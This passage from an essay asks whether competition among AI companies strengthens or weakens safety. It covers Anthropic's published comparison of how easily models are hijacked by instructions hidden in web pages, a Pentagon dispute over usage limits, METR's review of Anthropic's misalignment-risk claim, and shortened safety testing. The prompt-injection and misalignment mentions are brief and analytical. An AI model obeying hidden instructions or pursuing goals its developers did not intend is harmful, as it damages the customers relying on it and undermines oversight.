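Safety can also attract business customers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made this commercial argument at the White House, saying that "safety is how trust is earned." When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a comparison in which the model was harder to hijack than its competitors with instructions hidden in a web page or document. Customers have good reason to pay for this protection because such an attack would harm them directly. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has compared the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a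 car manufacturer publishing its crash tests.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of companies' spending on language models, ahead of OpenAI with 27 percent. By that estimate, a company known for caution was leading a large market. Claude was also popular because it was good at writing software, so the figures don't show how much customers paid for safety.

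Some customers want fewer restrictions. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the government moved to stop using its products, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, so it may not have offered a more lenient product. Still, Anthropic was in a similar position to a New York garage that tests emissions strictly, because its customer was ready to go elsewhere.

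In an October 2026 review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and wasn't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outsider examine its claim. But if METR is right, leading a race to the top on safety has not yet made Anthropic's safeguards good enough for more capable models.

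### What a company would have done without rivals

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2024 if Google had been two years behind, so the closest substitute is to compare OpenAI with itself at an earlier date. It tested GPT-4 for months when it had a clear lead and some later models for days when it didn't, which is what the race models predict. But in between, the company also grew several times larger, replaced most of its board, gained hundreds of millions of users, automated much of its testing and learned from earlier releases. Any of these changes could have shortened the tests even if no rival had drawn closer.

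Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of competition. xAI published less about Grok 4 than Anthropic did about its models, but Musk and Amodei might run their companies differently regardless of competition. A company without rivals might not be careful either, as the early complaints about OpenAI's security suggest. A company that expected no competition might also have raised less money and built less powerful models, which would have needed less testing.

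Researchers could better measure how competition affects safety testing if AI developers registered the planned length of their safety tests and the planned release date before testing began, much as drug companies register their trials. They could then compare tests that were underway when a rival unexpectedly released a strong model with tests that had finished just before, to see whether the later ones became shorter. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could collect these records and note how much staff and computing power each company gives to safety.
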